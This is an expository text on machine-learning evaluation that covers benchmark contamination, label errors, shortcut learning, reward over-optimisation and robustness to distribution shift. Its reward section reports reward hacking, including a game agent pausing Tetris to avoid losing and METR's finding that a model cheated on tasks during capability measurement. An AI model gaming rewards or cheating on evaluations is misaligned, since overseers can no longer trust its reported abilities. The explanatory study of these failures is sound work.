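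One result supports the method. StarCoder, a model whose training data included the programming problems in APPS, had a sensitivity of about 0.8 on that benchmark, far above the other models. But its training data also included CodeContest, another of the benchmarks, and the researchers report no comparably high sensitivity there. Sensitivity was unexpectedly low on Defects4J and CVEFixes, two benchmarks that many researchers suspect are contaminated. Djiré and colleagues read this mainly as a sign of real generalisation, though they concede that a model that has seen many copies of a problem might tolerate small changes to it. Sensitivity can also be low because a model performs badly both before and after the change. High sensitivity doesn't prove memorisation, because a model that hasn't learned the task well may fail when the wording changes.

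Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, used three methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, and claim that all three point to widespread contamination. The evidence is much weaker than that:

- They searched the web for 513 questions and flagged 13.8% because a good part of the question and its correct answer appeared in the results. This shows that a model could have trained on those questions, but not that any model did. Their estimate that contamination adds about 5 points in science and engineering subjects comes from multiplying accuracy, the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, so it is not a measurement.
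- They had GPT-4o reword 100 questions. Average accuracy across six models fell from 61.5% to 56.4% on paraphrases, and to 54.5% when descriptions replaced the names of key things. The new wording may simply have been harder or less clear. GPT-4o's own accuracy rose by 8.9 points on the paraphrases it had written.
- They hid a word of the question, or one of the wrong answers, and asked the models to restore it. On average this flagged 72.5% of the questions. They put the chance rate at about 5% for restoring at least half of a hidden answer, and at nearly zero for restoring a hidden word exactly. But anyone who knows the subject can often guess a missing word from its context. Hiding words in newly written questions would have been a fairer comparison.

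With the third method, DeepSeek-R1 never restored a hidden word exactly, while the other models restored at least half. It also got only 29% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. A fault in how Reddy and Karmakar's software read the model's answers seems much more likely than their suggestion that the model had memorised the ideas behind the questions without the wording.

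Outsiders can rarely determine whether a model was trained on particular test questions, because most developers don't publish their training data. Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by inserting test questions into training data, as Hubble did with WinoGrande, but this requires training new models.

### Wrong answers in the test

A wrong label in a test set usually lowers a good model's score, but it raises the score of a model that makes the same mistake, perhaps because the model learned from training labels with the same errors. If 6% of a test's labels are wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 94%. A model that scores 97% must be reproducing at least half of the wrong labels.

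*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3% of the labels in ten popular test sets are wrong. The figure is at least 6% for ImageNet's validation set, which researchers commonly use as its test set. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels, and paid annotators then checked them. Large networks tended to agree with the wrong labels more often than small ones, and were often less accurate on the same images once the labels were corrected. A larger network's lead on a benchmark can therefore come partly from reproducing errors in the labels.

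In programming benchmarks, the equivalent of a wrong label is a faulty test. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real bugs in open-source software, and a model solves a problem if its fix passes a set of tests. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve. At least 59.4% of them had tests that reject correct solutions. We cannot apply that rate to the other 362 problems, because OpenAI audited the ones most likely to be faulty, but the faulty problems it found make up at least 16% of the benchmark.

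The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. A model that has memorized the official repair can pass a test that would reject other correct repairs, so higher scores among the top models may partly reflect better memorization. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

Even tests written by experts can contain errors. FrontierMath is a collection of very difficult mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. In June 2026 Epoch AI issued a corrected version that addressed errors in 42% of the problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43, so scores before and after the correction are not directly comparable.

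### Private, renewed and generated tests

Keeping a test's questions secret prevents contamination as long as they stay secret. Anyone who tests a commercial model through its developer's servers sends the questions to the developer, so the test's owner needs an assurance that nobody will train on them. Secrecy does not solve the problem of reusing a test, because developers can still adapt their models to the scores they receive. Kaggle reduces this problem by revealing the final scores only once. Secrecy also makes errors in the answer key harder to find, since few outsiders can check the test.

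A renewed test replaces its questions regularly, so that a model can be scored on questions written after its training data were collected. Each set of questions offers this protection only for a time. LBPP, a set of 161 Python problems, was new in July 2024, but the training data of a model trained on later web text may well include it. Each new edition may also differ in difficulty, which makes scores from different years hard to compare. One way to check for this is to test an old model whose training data predate both editions. If its score also falls on the new edition, the new questions are probably harder.

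Procedural generation, in which a program writes new questions on demand, makes it useless to memorise particular answers. The program can usually compute the correct answers too, although a bug in it may spoil thousands of questions at once. But developers can train a model on unlimited output from the same program or a similar one, and a high score then shows that the model has mastered that family of questions. This is enough if we care only about that family, such as modular division in the grokking experiments, but it is weak evidence of skill in programming or mathematics generally. For many tasks, such as judging a legal argument, nobody knows how to write a program that produces both realistic questions and reliable answers.

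## Patterns that work in the training data for the wrong reason

A secret, newly written test with a correct answer key can still overstate what a model has learned, because shortcuts such as "snow means dog" also work on new examples from the same source as the training data. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines a shortcut as a rule that does well on such examples but fails on data that differ from them systematically. A shortcut relies on a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the correct answer that holds in the data but isn't part of the task.

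Geirhos and colleagues demonstrated the problem with a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than random guessing when the researchers changed the positions. At least three rules fitted the training data: location, shape, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. Nothing in the data indicated that shape was the intended rule, so networks with equal test scores can behave differently in use.

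### Cows and camels

Suppose a collection contains 500 photographs of cows and 500 of camels, with 95% of the cows standing on grass and 95% of the camels on sand. One model classifies the photographs using only the background. Another uses the animal's shape and is right 93% of the time on either background.

| Accuracy in % | All 1,000 photographs | The 950 with the usual background | The 50 with the unusual background |
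|---|---|---|---|
| Background rule | 95 | 100 | 0 |
| Shape rule | 93 | 93 | 93 |

Worst-group accuracy is a model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. The groups here are the four combinations of animal and background, so the background rule has a worst-group accuracy of 0% and the shape rule 93%.

The background rule has lower error than the shape rule, both on the training photographs and on new ones from the same source, so it does not overfit by comparison. Even a model given both rules' predictions should ignore shape, because the background rule is right more often when the two disagree. Only the background rule is right in 6.65% of photographs (0.95 × 0.07), and only the shape rule is right in 4.65% (0.05 × 0.93).

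The ranking reverses in a region where animals stand on grass and sand equally often, because the background rule scores 50% there while the shape rule still scores 93%. The shape rule is better wherever fewer than 93% of the animals have their usual background.

### Why training finds the easy rule first

Gradient descent can favour the background even more than these accuracies justify. Let a model compute the score

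w₁b + w₂s

where a positive score means "cow". The background feature b is +3 for grass and −3 for sand, and the shape feature s is +1 for a cow's shape and −1 for a camel's. The background feature is larger in this example because the background fills most of the picture.

With the usual classification loss, each step changes a weight in proportion to the average of (1 − p) × y × feature, where p is the probability the model assigns to the correct label, and y is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. Both weights start at zero, so p starts at 0.5 for every photograph. The average of y × b is 3 × (0.95 − 0.05) = 2.7 for the background feature b, and the average of y × s is 0.93 − 0.07 = 0.86 for the shape feature s. The background weight therefore grows about three times as fast as the shape weight at first. Since b is also three times as large as s, the background's effect on the score grows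 about nine times as fast as the shape's.

The model then learns shape more slowly. Suppose it has learned to give 95% probability to whichever animal usually goes with the background. The average of 1 − p is now 0.95 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, so the shape weight grows at only 19% of its original speed. Half of this remaining growth comes from the 50 unusual photographs. A large network can eliminate that half by memorising those 50, which doesn't help it classify unusual photographs outside the training set.

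Which feature is easiest to learn depends on the network as well as the data. A convolutional network, which applies the same operations at every position in a picture, would have avoided the location rule for stars and moons. (Geirhos and colleagues think that shortcuts also partly explain adversarial examples.)

### X-rays from different hospitals

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They measured AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. A network trained on NIH and Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.931 on held-out images from the same two sources, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

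The network probably achieved much of the higher figure by recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images, so ranking images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each hospital, the network's AUC was only 0.805 (Mount Sinai) and 0.733 (NIH). Another network identified the hospital correctly for over 99.9% of these images. One clue was a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the picture, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

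To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built five datasets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every dataset, 5% of the patients had pneumonia, but the share of those cases from each hospital varied. The second column below gives the AUC that would result from ranking patients by hospital alone.

| Pneumonia rate, Mount Sinai / NIH | Hospital alone | Network, same two hospitals | Network, Indiana |
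|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% / 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the hospital an image came from predicted pneumonia, the network did better on images from the two hospitals it was trained on, but not on those from Indiana. The Indiana data contained only 39 cases of pneumonia, so the apparent decline could be partly chance. The gap between the last two columns is much better established. All the figures come from held-out images, and Zech and colleagues stress that the problem is distinct from ordinary overfitting.

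*AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) studied a more extreme case. Developers of several early COVID-19 detectors had taken positive X-rays from one source and negative ones from another, so any consistent difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The researchers rebuilt such a dataset from 408 positive images, most of them cropped from scientific publications, and 112,120 NIH images. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. The gap between the two tests was just as large for simpler models, which is evidence that excess capacity did not cause it.

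DeGrave and colleagues also took one COVID-19-positive and one negative image and swapped the markers that label the patient's left or right side. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 fell by a factor of about 280 for the positive image and rose by a factor of about a million for the negative one. Random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These figures are for one pair of images and may not be typical, but the swap is direct evidence that the markers influenced the predictions.

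Testing at another hospital does not reveal every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could still recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at new hospitals, so a rule based on either might keep working there. Zech and colleagues discuss chest tubes, which doctors use to treat a collapsed lung. A network that detects the tube could do well at every hospital and still miss untreated patients, who have no tube yet and most need a diagnosis. It therefore seems better to define a shortcut as a rule that does not match the intended task, and to treat failure on new data as a common symptom.

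Careful data collection helps, but it is hard to know when it has been careful enough. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that image sharpness and contrast predicted the diagnosis in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, but not in three collections that medical professionals had curated. Other shortcuts may remain. When DeGrave's group trained networks on positive and negative images all from the Valencia region, the networks also did much worse on outside data.

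### Sentence forms and missing images

Language models can use the grammatical form of a sentence as a shortcut. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OLMo 2 models on facts from Wikipedia and gave each subject area its own sentence form, defined by a sequence of parts of speech. The 13-billion-parameter model then completed 94% of facts correctly when the sentence form matched the subject, but only 40% when the form belonged to another subject. When antonyms replaced key words, accuracy in the matching form was still 93%, although the sentences no longer expressed the right relation. Using random words with the correct parts of speech reduced accuracy to 13%, so the form alone was rarely enough to produce the correct answer.

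Shaib and colleagues also tested finished models, but that evidence is weaker. They classed a template as familiar if the model answered correctly with its original wording. When GPT-4o judged the sentiment of short messages, its accuracy on prompts reworded with synonyms was 69% for familiar templates and 36% for the rest. However, a model will tend to do worse on reworded versions of templates it has already failed, whether or not it relies on a shortcut. Shaib and colleagues call the GPT-4o results speculative, because they could not confirm that the model's training data included these templates. They did not test any reasoning models.

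Medical benchmarks that combine images with text can let a model score well without the image. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-5 on 175 questions that clinicians had helped select because they require the image. The model got 66% right with the image and 38% without it, compared with 20% for random guessing. When the researchers replaced all four wrong options with irrelevant ones, its score fell to 20% without the image and rose to 91% with it. The original wrong options had apparently helped the model guess.

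However, there is good evidence that the pictures often determined GPT-5's answers. Gu and colleagues replaced the pictures in 40 questions so that a previously wrong option became correct, and accuracy fell from 83% to 52%. They interpret the fall as a sign of brittle associations between pictures and answers, although they concede that the new pictures may have been harder. But a model that ignored the pictures would have repeated its old answers, most of which were now wrong, and scored well below 52%.

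Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, found that four leading models kept an average of 70–80% of their accuracy on six benchmarks when the images were missing. They also fine-tuned a small text-only model on the public training questions of ReXVQA, a benchmark about chest X-rays. On held-out questions, it beat all the leading multimodal models they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. The model had no access to the X-rays, so its success must have come from the wording and structure of the questions.

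A model that answers medical questions accurately without the image may be using a shortcut, or it may be legitimately inferring the diagnosis from the patient's history. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, tried to distinguish these explanations. Across six datasets, open models averaged 62.6% accuracy with the full question, 54.0% without the image, and 29.7% with only the answer options. The researchers then edited 306 questions in which the right option was conspicuously longer or more specific than the others. Removing this clue lowered accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, though some of the drop may have occurred because the edits made wrong options more plausible.

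Wang and colleagues also assembled 1,000 questions with fewer shortcuts. Accuracy on this set without the image was 5.2%, well below what guessing would normally give, perhaps because the selection favoured questions whose text misled the models. Accuracy with the full question was just 26.6%. In a sample of 70 errors, 29 were mainly due to faults in the question or the data, so a low score on the set does not reflect poor visual reasoning alone.

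### Shortcuts to a reward

In reinforcement learning, a model can also learn a behaviour that earns rewards in training for the wrong reason. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent (a model that chooses actions) trained on CoinRun, a video game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it often ignored the coin and ran to the right end.

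Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent's skills carry over to a new setting but it pursues an unintended goal. The reward was correct throughout, but in the training levels the agent could earn it either by aiming for the coin or by going right. Moving the coin in a small share of the training levels greatly reduced the problem.

In reward hacking, by contrast, the reward is a poor measure of the task, and the model exploits the difference. Geirhos and colleagues mention an algorithm that learned to pause Tetris to avoid losing. Training on more varied games would not have corrected this, because pausing would still have prevented a loss.

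For language models, the reward often comes from another model that predicts which replies people would prefer. Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied the effect of optimising such a reward in 2022. Because asking people is expensive, they used a large reward model as a substitute for human judgement and trained smaller ones on its preferences. As they optimised replies for a smaller model's score, the large model's score rose at first but then fell, an effect called reward over-optimisation.

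The simplest way to optimise replies is to generate n of them and keep the one with the highest learned reward. Gao and colleagues measured the resulting change by d, the square root of the KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two distributions) between the selected replies and the original ones. For this method d² = ln n − (n − 1)/n, and the large model's score closely followed

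d(α − βd)

where α and β are fitted constants. The score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to choosing the best of about 1,400 replies. Reinforcement learning gave a similar curve, with ln d in place of the d inside the brackets. Larger reward models and more preference data delayed or reduced the damage.

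This fall in quality means that the reward model makes its worst errors on the replies it scores most highly. Selecting replies that scored well by chance would not cause such a fall. If the learned reward were true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, each additional point of reward would still bring half a point of quality on average. However, the experiment shows this only relative to another, large reward model, whose preferences don't exactly match people's.

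Reward hacking can also make a model's abilities hard to measure. The research organisation METR measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds half the time, which it calls the model's time horizon. In June 2026 METR reported that its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how it scored attempts in which the model cheated, and it did not consider the figures robust. Counting these attempts as successes credits the model with work it did not do, but counting them as failures may underestimate the model, because it might have completed some of the tasks without cheating.

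### Remedies and what they require

If researchers know which group each photograph belongs to, they can balance the groups. Keeping 25 photographs of each combination of animal and background would reduce the background rule's training accuracy to 50%, but would mean discarding 900 of the 1,000 photographs. Counting each unusual photograph 19 times gives the same balance without discarding any. Another method, group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss.

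Reweighting has little effect on a network that fits every training example, because the loss is then close to zero in every group. Unusual examples that the network has merely memorised do not help it classify new ones. Shiori Sagawa and colleagues showed this in 2019 with pictures of waterbirds and landbirds, 95% of them on the matching background. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of about 97% on average but about 60% in the worst group. Minimising the worst group's loss raised accuracy in that group to about 77%, and adding strong weight decay raised it to about 85%.

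Another method takes less computation because it retrains only the last layer, which combines a network's features into an answer. In 2022 Polina Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks normally on the same kind of bird pictures, then refitted the last layer on a small set with groups of equal size. Worst-group accuracy rose from about 75% to about 93%. The networks had evidently learned useful features of the birds but had given them too little weight, as in the calculation for cows and camels. The method can't help if a network never learned the intended feature.

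Counterfactual data break a spurious correlation by changing only the parts of an example that matter to the answer. Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues asked people to edit film reviews just enough to reverse the sentiment, so the correct label changed but details such as the film's genre stayed the same. Models trained only on the original reviews did badly on the edited ones, but models trained on both did well on both. Editing takes a lot of human work, and the editors have to know what should determine the answer, but they don't have to list every shortcut a model might learn.

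Balancing groups and refitting the last layer normally require researchers to label the shortcut for at least some examples. Both methods also need examples that contradict the shortcut. If every positive X-ray comes from one source and every negative X-ray from another, as in DeGrave's first dataset, two of the four combinations of label and source have no examples, so reweighting cannot balance them.

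Some methods are meant for shortcuts that nobody has identified. In 2021, Evan Liu and colleagues proposed training a model briefly, then training a second one with extra weight on the examples the first got wrong. In the photograph collection, these would mostly be the 50 unusual photographs. But the method can also give extra weight to mislabelled examples. Liu and colleagues also still used group labels on validation data to tune it.

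*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025) recommends cross-validating a model on an image benchmark's questions with the images removed, to find out which questions it can learn to answer from text patterns. Revising VSI-Bench, a test of spatial reasoning, with this method lowered a model's score without images from 44.7 to 32.0. The method detected few learnable patterns in another benchmark, MMMU, although GPT-4o could answer 52.3% of its multiple-choice questions without the image.

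Removing one known clue may leave others that carry the same information. Geirhos and colleagues describe an Amazon hiring tool that favoured men and could infer an applicant's gender from the name of an all-women's college, even without the applicant's name. The Gradient's *Shortcuts*, by three of the same researchers, concludes that we will probably never fully solve the problem. At Mount Sinai, a network distinguished inpatient X-rays from emergency department X-rays with 100% accuracy. Zech and colleagues discovered only after examining the images by hand that the emergency department's were stored with inverted colours.

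## Robustness when conditions differ from the training data

Shortcuts are only one reason a model may do worse in use than in testing. It may also do worse because a camera gets dirty, a disease becomes rarer, or a hospital changes its definition of an illness. Robustness means keeping performance under a stated set of changes, so calling a model "robust" has no definite meaning without that set. No model can withstand every possible change. For example, if the correct answer to every yes-or-no question were reversed, a model with 95% accuracy would drop to 5%.

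How well a system performs under new conditions can depend on what has changed. *Do What You Say* (2025) describes SEAL, a method for controlling robots that succeeded in more than 91% of attempts when researchers reworded the instructions, but in only 45% when the visual scene changed severely. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) reports similar differences for language models. On one task, a new currency format lowered accuracy from 96% to 91%, while typing errors lowered it to 80%. On another, switching to a different language lowered accuracy from 98% to 83%, and rephrasing the question template lowered it to 71%.

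### Covariate, label and concept shift

Let p(x) be the distribution of inputs, p(y) the distribution of correct answers, and p(y|x) the probability of each answer given the input. The distribution of complete examples is

p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

and a shift can affect any of these factors.

In covariate shift, p(x) changes but p(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of daytime photographs and 20% of night-time ones. If 10% of the training and test photographs were taken at night, its test error is 3.8%. If the share of night photographs rises to half when the model is in use, its error rises to 11%, even though its error rates for day and night photographs haven't changed. Engineers can correct for this by weighting each training example by p′(x)/p(x), where p′ is the new distribution. Here the weights are 5 for night photographs and about 0.56 for daytime ones.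 Like reweighting groups, this fails if the training data contain no night photographs.

*Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors* (Lipton, Wang and Smola, 2018) defines label shift as a change in p(y) that leaves p(x|y) the same. Its motivating example is medical: diseases cause symptoms, so an epidemic can change how many patients are ill without changing what the illness looks like. Under such a shift, a test that detects 90% of ill people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of healthy people (its specificity) would keep both rates.

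| Among 1,000 people | Half are ill | 5% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people with a positive result | 450 | 45 |
| Healthy people with a positive result | 50 | 95 |
| Share of positive results that are right | 90% | 32% |

The test gives the right result for 900 of the 1,000 people in each column. But a doctor who learned to trust positive results where half the patients were ill would be wrong about two-thirds of the positive results where only 5% of patients are ill.

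One can estimate the new prevalence, π, without knowing who is ill. The share of positive results is q = 0.9π + 0.1(1 − π), so π = (q − 0.1) / 0.8. If 14% of results are positive, π is 5%. Lipton and colleagues extend this calculation to many categories, using a table of how often a model confuses each category with every other. The model may be inaccurate, as long as the table is an invertible matrix. But the method assumes that p(x|y) stays the same. If the new patients had milder illness, so that the test detected only 60% of cases, a true prevalence of 8% would also produce 14% positive results, and the estimate would still be 5%.

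Concept shift is a change in p(y|x), the relationship between input and answer. The growing safety of Swiss motorways was an example. If p(x) stays the same, unlabelled data cannot reveal such a change. The categories overlap. Label shift normally changes p(y|x) as well, as it did for the positive test results. A move to another hospital can change the patients, the equipment and the definition of the disease at once.

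### Corrupted images and natural shifts

The easiest way to test robustness is to alter an existing test set. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, created ImageNet-C by applying effects such as noise, blur and fog to ImageNet's test photographs. ResNet networks were more accurate than the older AlexNet, but corruption increased their error rates by about as much. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which counts 75 generated corruptions in ImageNet-C, quotes researchers who think such benchmarks often underestimate robustness because models are tested without prior information about each corruption. In practice, a camera with a dirty lens would give a model the same corruption repeatedly, so the model could adapt to it.

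Corruptions are precise and easy to produce, but they may not resemble the changes that occur when a model is in use. Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) therefore assembled *WILDS*, a benchmark of shifts from real applications. In one of its datasets, models train on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and are tested on images from 2016 to 2018, and the score is their accuracy in the region where they do worst. In another, the test photographs of wild animals come from cameras at new locations. In a third, models are tested on detecting tumours in tissue samples from a hospital that supplied no training data.

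Theory places only loose limits on how much accuracy can change under such shifts. The usual bound is that accuracy can change by at most the distance between the two distributions, measured on a scale from 0 to 1. If the distance is 0.3, a model with 90% accuracy before the shift could have anywhere from 60% to 100% after it.

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found a much more regular pattern in experiments with over 3,000 models. They converted accuracies with Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, and plotted accuracy after a shift against accuracy before it. On many datasets the models lay close to a straight line:

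Φ⁻¹(accuracy after) ≈ a + b × Φ⁻¹(accuracy before)

In the simplified account of the rebuilt CIFAR-10 test, the new images lower every network's accuracy by 0.45 on the transformed scale, which corresponds to a = −0.45 and b = 1. In the table, R² is the share of the variation in transformed accuracy after the shift that the line accounts for.

| Shift | Models | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 to a rebuilt test (CIFAR-10.2) | 1,060 | 0.997 |
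| ImageNet to a rebuilt test (ImageNetV2) | 219 | 0.996 |
| Satellite images: later years, worst region | 162 | 0.984 |
| Wildlife: new cameras, networks pretrained on ImageNet | 66 | 0.881 |
| Wildlife: new cameras, networks trained from scratch | 63 | 0.536 |

Changing a model's size, regularisation or training time, or the amount of training data from the same source, usually moved the model along the line and rarely moved it off.

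### Distance above the line

If more accurate models generally do better after a shift, higher accuracy in the new setting does not show that a technique has made a model less sensitive to change. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore measure effective robustness, the distance above the line:

ρ(f) = accuracy after − β(accuracy before)

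where β gives the accuracy after the shift that is typical of ordinary models with the same accuracy before it. In an example of theirs, model A drops from 80% to 75% and model B from 90% to 76%. If we use the simplified CIFAR-10 line for β, ordinary models with those starting accuracies would drop to about 65% and 80%. Model A's effective robustness is then about +10 percentage points and model B's about −4, although B is slightly more accurate in the new setting.

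Taori and colleagues also measure relative robustness, which is how much adding a technique to a model changes its accuracy after the shift. This can disagree with effective robustness. On a test using neighbouring video frames, networks trained on deliberately altered images had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points, but for one common architecture the average relative robustness was −8.5 points. The networks lost less accuracy than expected but were still less accurate after the shift than networks trained normally. A hospital choosing between two models should care about their accuracy on its own patients, so effective robustness is mainly useful to researchers who want to know why one model is more robust than another.

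### Equal test scores, different behaviour

For the tissue samples, accuracy before the shift is a poor predictor of accuracy after it. Miller and colleagues found that models with 95% accuracy before the shift ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% after it. The spread remained wide when they averaged each model's results over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not eliminate it.

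*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller et al., 2020) calls a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently in use. Suppose a model predicts the temperature from the readings x₁ and x₂ of two thermometers that always agree in the training data. Every rule w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ with w₁ + w₂ = 1 makes the same predictions on that data, so no test from the same source can distinguish these rules. If the second thermometer breaks and reads 0 when the true temperature is 20 degrees, the prediction is 20w₁, which can be anything from 0 to 20 degrees if the weights are between 0 and 1.

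*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) gives an extreme example. Small language models learned to turn statements into questions, either by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front or by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb, which is the correct rule. Both rules give the same answer for every sentence in the ordinary test, so models that had learned either one scored nearly 100%. The rules give different answers for sentences like "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", which the first rule turns into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" On these sentences, models using the correct rule still scored nearly 100%, while the others scored nearly 0%.

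Choosing the model with the best ordinary test score can therefore be a mistake. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, warn that studies selecting models this way will miss the best ones whenever higher accuracy before a shift comes with lower accuracy after it. *Neural Coherence* (2025) similarly concludes that, when choosing training data, one cannot know in advance whether validation accuracy will track accuracy on the target task.

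### Subgroups hidden by averages

Even when accuracy after a shift clearly rises with accuracy before it, a model with a higher average can do worse on some cases. Suppose model A was more accurate than model B before a shift. After the shift, A scores 95% and B 75% on half of the cases, but A scores 60% and B 70% on the other half. A has the higher average, 77.5% against 72.5%, but is the worse choice for the second half.

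Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for test data on which models that were more accurate before a shift tended to be less accurate after it. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four collections to recognise whether an image showed any abnormality, and tested them on a fifth. Across all 71,433 test images, the models' accuracy before and after the shift had a correlation of 0.86. The researchers then searched for a large subset of the images with the lowest possible correlation and checked it on models not used in the search. On the resulting subset of 55,000 images, 77% of the total, the correlation was −0.60.

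The check on separate models makes it unlikely that the search just found noise. Random subsets also kept the positive correlation, and the images that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero. Salaudeen and colleagues conclude that shortcuts cause the reversals. The selected X-rays included a higher share of patients with certain conditions of the membrane around the lungs (68%, against 61% overall), which suggests that the subset is medically distinctive. But inconsistent labels could also contribute, because a better model is more likely to disagree with a wrong label. The size of the effect also varies. In PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, the largest subset with a clear negative correlation contained only 6% of the test images.

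Jarvis (2026), in *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that the model that is best on average could be the worst for 6–75% of new data. Those percentages refer to subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower, and a correlation of −0.3 is too weak to mean that the best model ranks last. Salaudeen and colleagues are more careful in the published abstract, writing only that the overall positive correlation "can be" a product of averaging.

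The reversals did not appear when the researchers tested vision-language models, which process both images and text, without further training. Correlations on the selected subsets ranged from 0.62 to 1.00. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the models might have been trained on both collections or on neither.

A language model's performance under one distribution shift is a poor predictor of its performance under another. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025) measured how OLMo2 and OPT models' scores on several shifted test sets correlated over the course of fine-tuning, controlling for ordinary test performance. Some pairs of test sets correlated positively and others negatively, and the sign for a given pair depended on the model.

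### Where robustness comes from

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. Of these, 86 used techniques intended to increase robustness, such as special data augmentation, and 30 had trained on much more data than usual. Many of the techniques worked against artificial changes, but hardly any gave consistent benefits under natural ones. Effective robustness to corruptions correlated at only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, so corruption benchmarks are a poor substitute for tests on new photographs.

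Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that helped under several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case on ImageNetV2, extra data reduced the expected drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Quantity alone was not enough. One network trained on 300 million images had an effective robustness of −0.23 points, and training on random fractions of ImageNet changed accuracy without changing effective robustness. Other methods helped on particular shifts. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, combining two augmentation methods gave an effective robustness of 11.2 points without extra data.

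CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in 2021, produced much larger gains. It learned to match 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. According to Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, its accuracy fell by 6 points on ImageNetV2, compared with 12 for most ImageNet models. (Many of the images in ImageNetV2 are simply harder, as Engstrom's group showed, but CLIP faced the same ones.)

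CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways, and Fang and colleagues tried to find which of them explained its robustness. They recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network to match these images with their text and another to predict their ordinary category labels. Learning from text gave no additional robustness. They also took 15 million images from another collection, turned the captions into category labels by searching them for category names, and trained a classifier without any language model. It did about as well as a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Of the changes they tested, only a different source of images produced large gains in effective robustness.

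This is good evidence that the variety of CLIP's data matters more than its use of language, although the experiments were far smaller than CLIP. The best model trained on the recovered captions classified 31.5% of ImageNet's test images correctly. The result also fits the definition of robustness as relative to a set of changes. A collection drawn from the whole web probably includes many sketches and paintings, so a test made of sketches is less of a shift for CLIP than for a network trained on ImageNet's photographs. Fine-tuning can undo the benefit, and Fang and colleagues cite work in which effective robustness declined almost steadily during the process.

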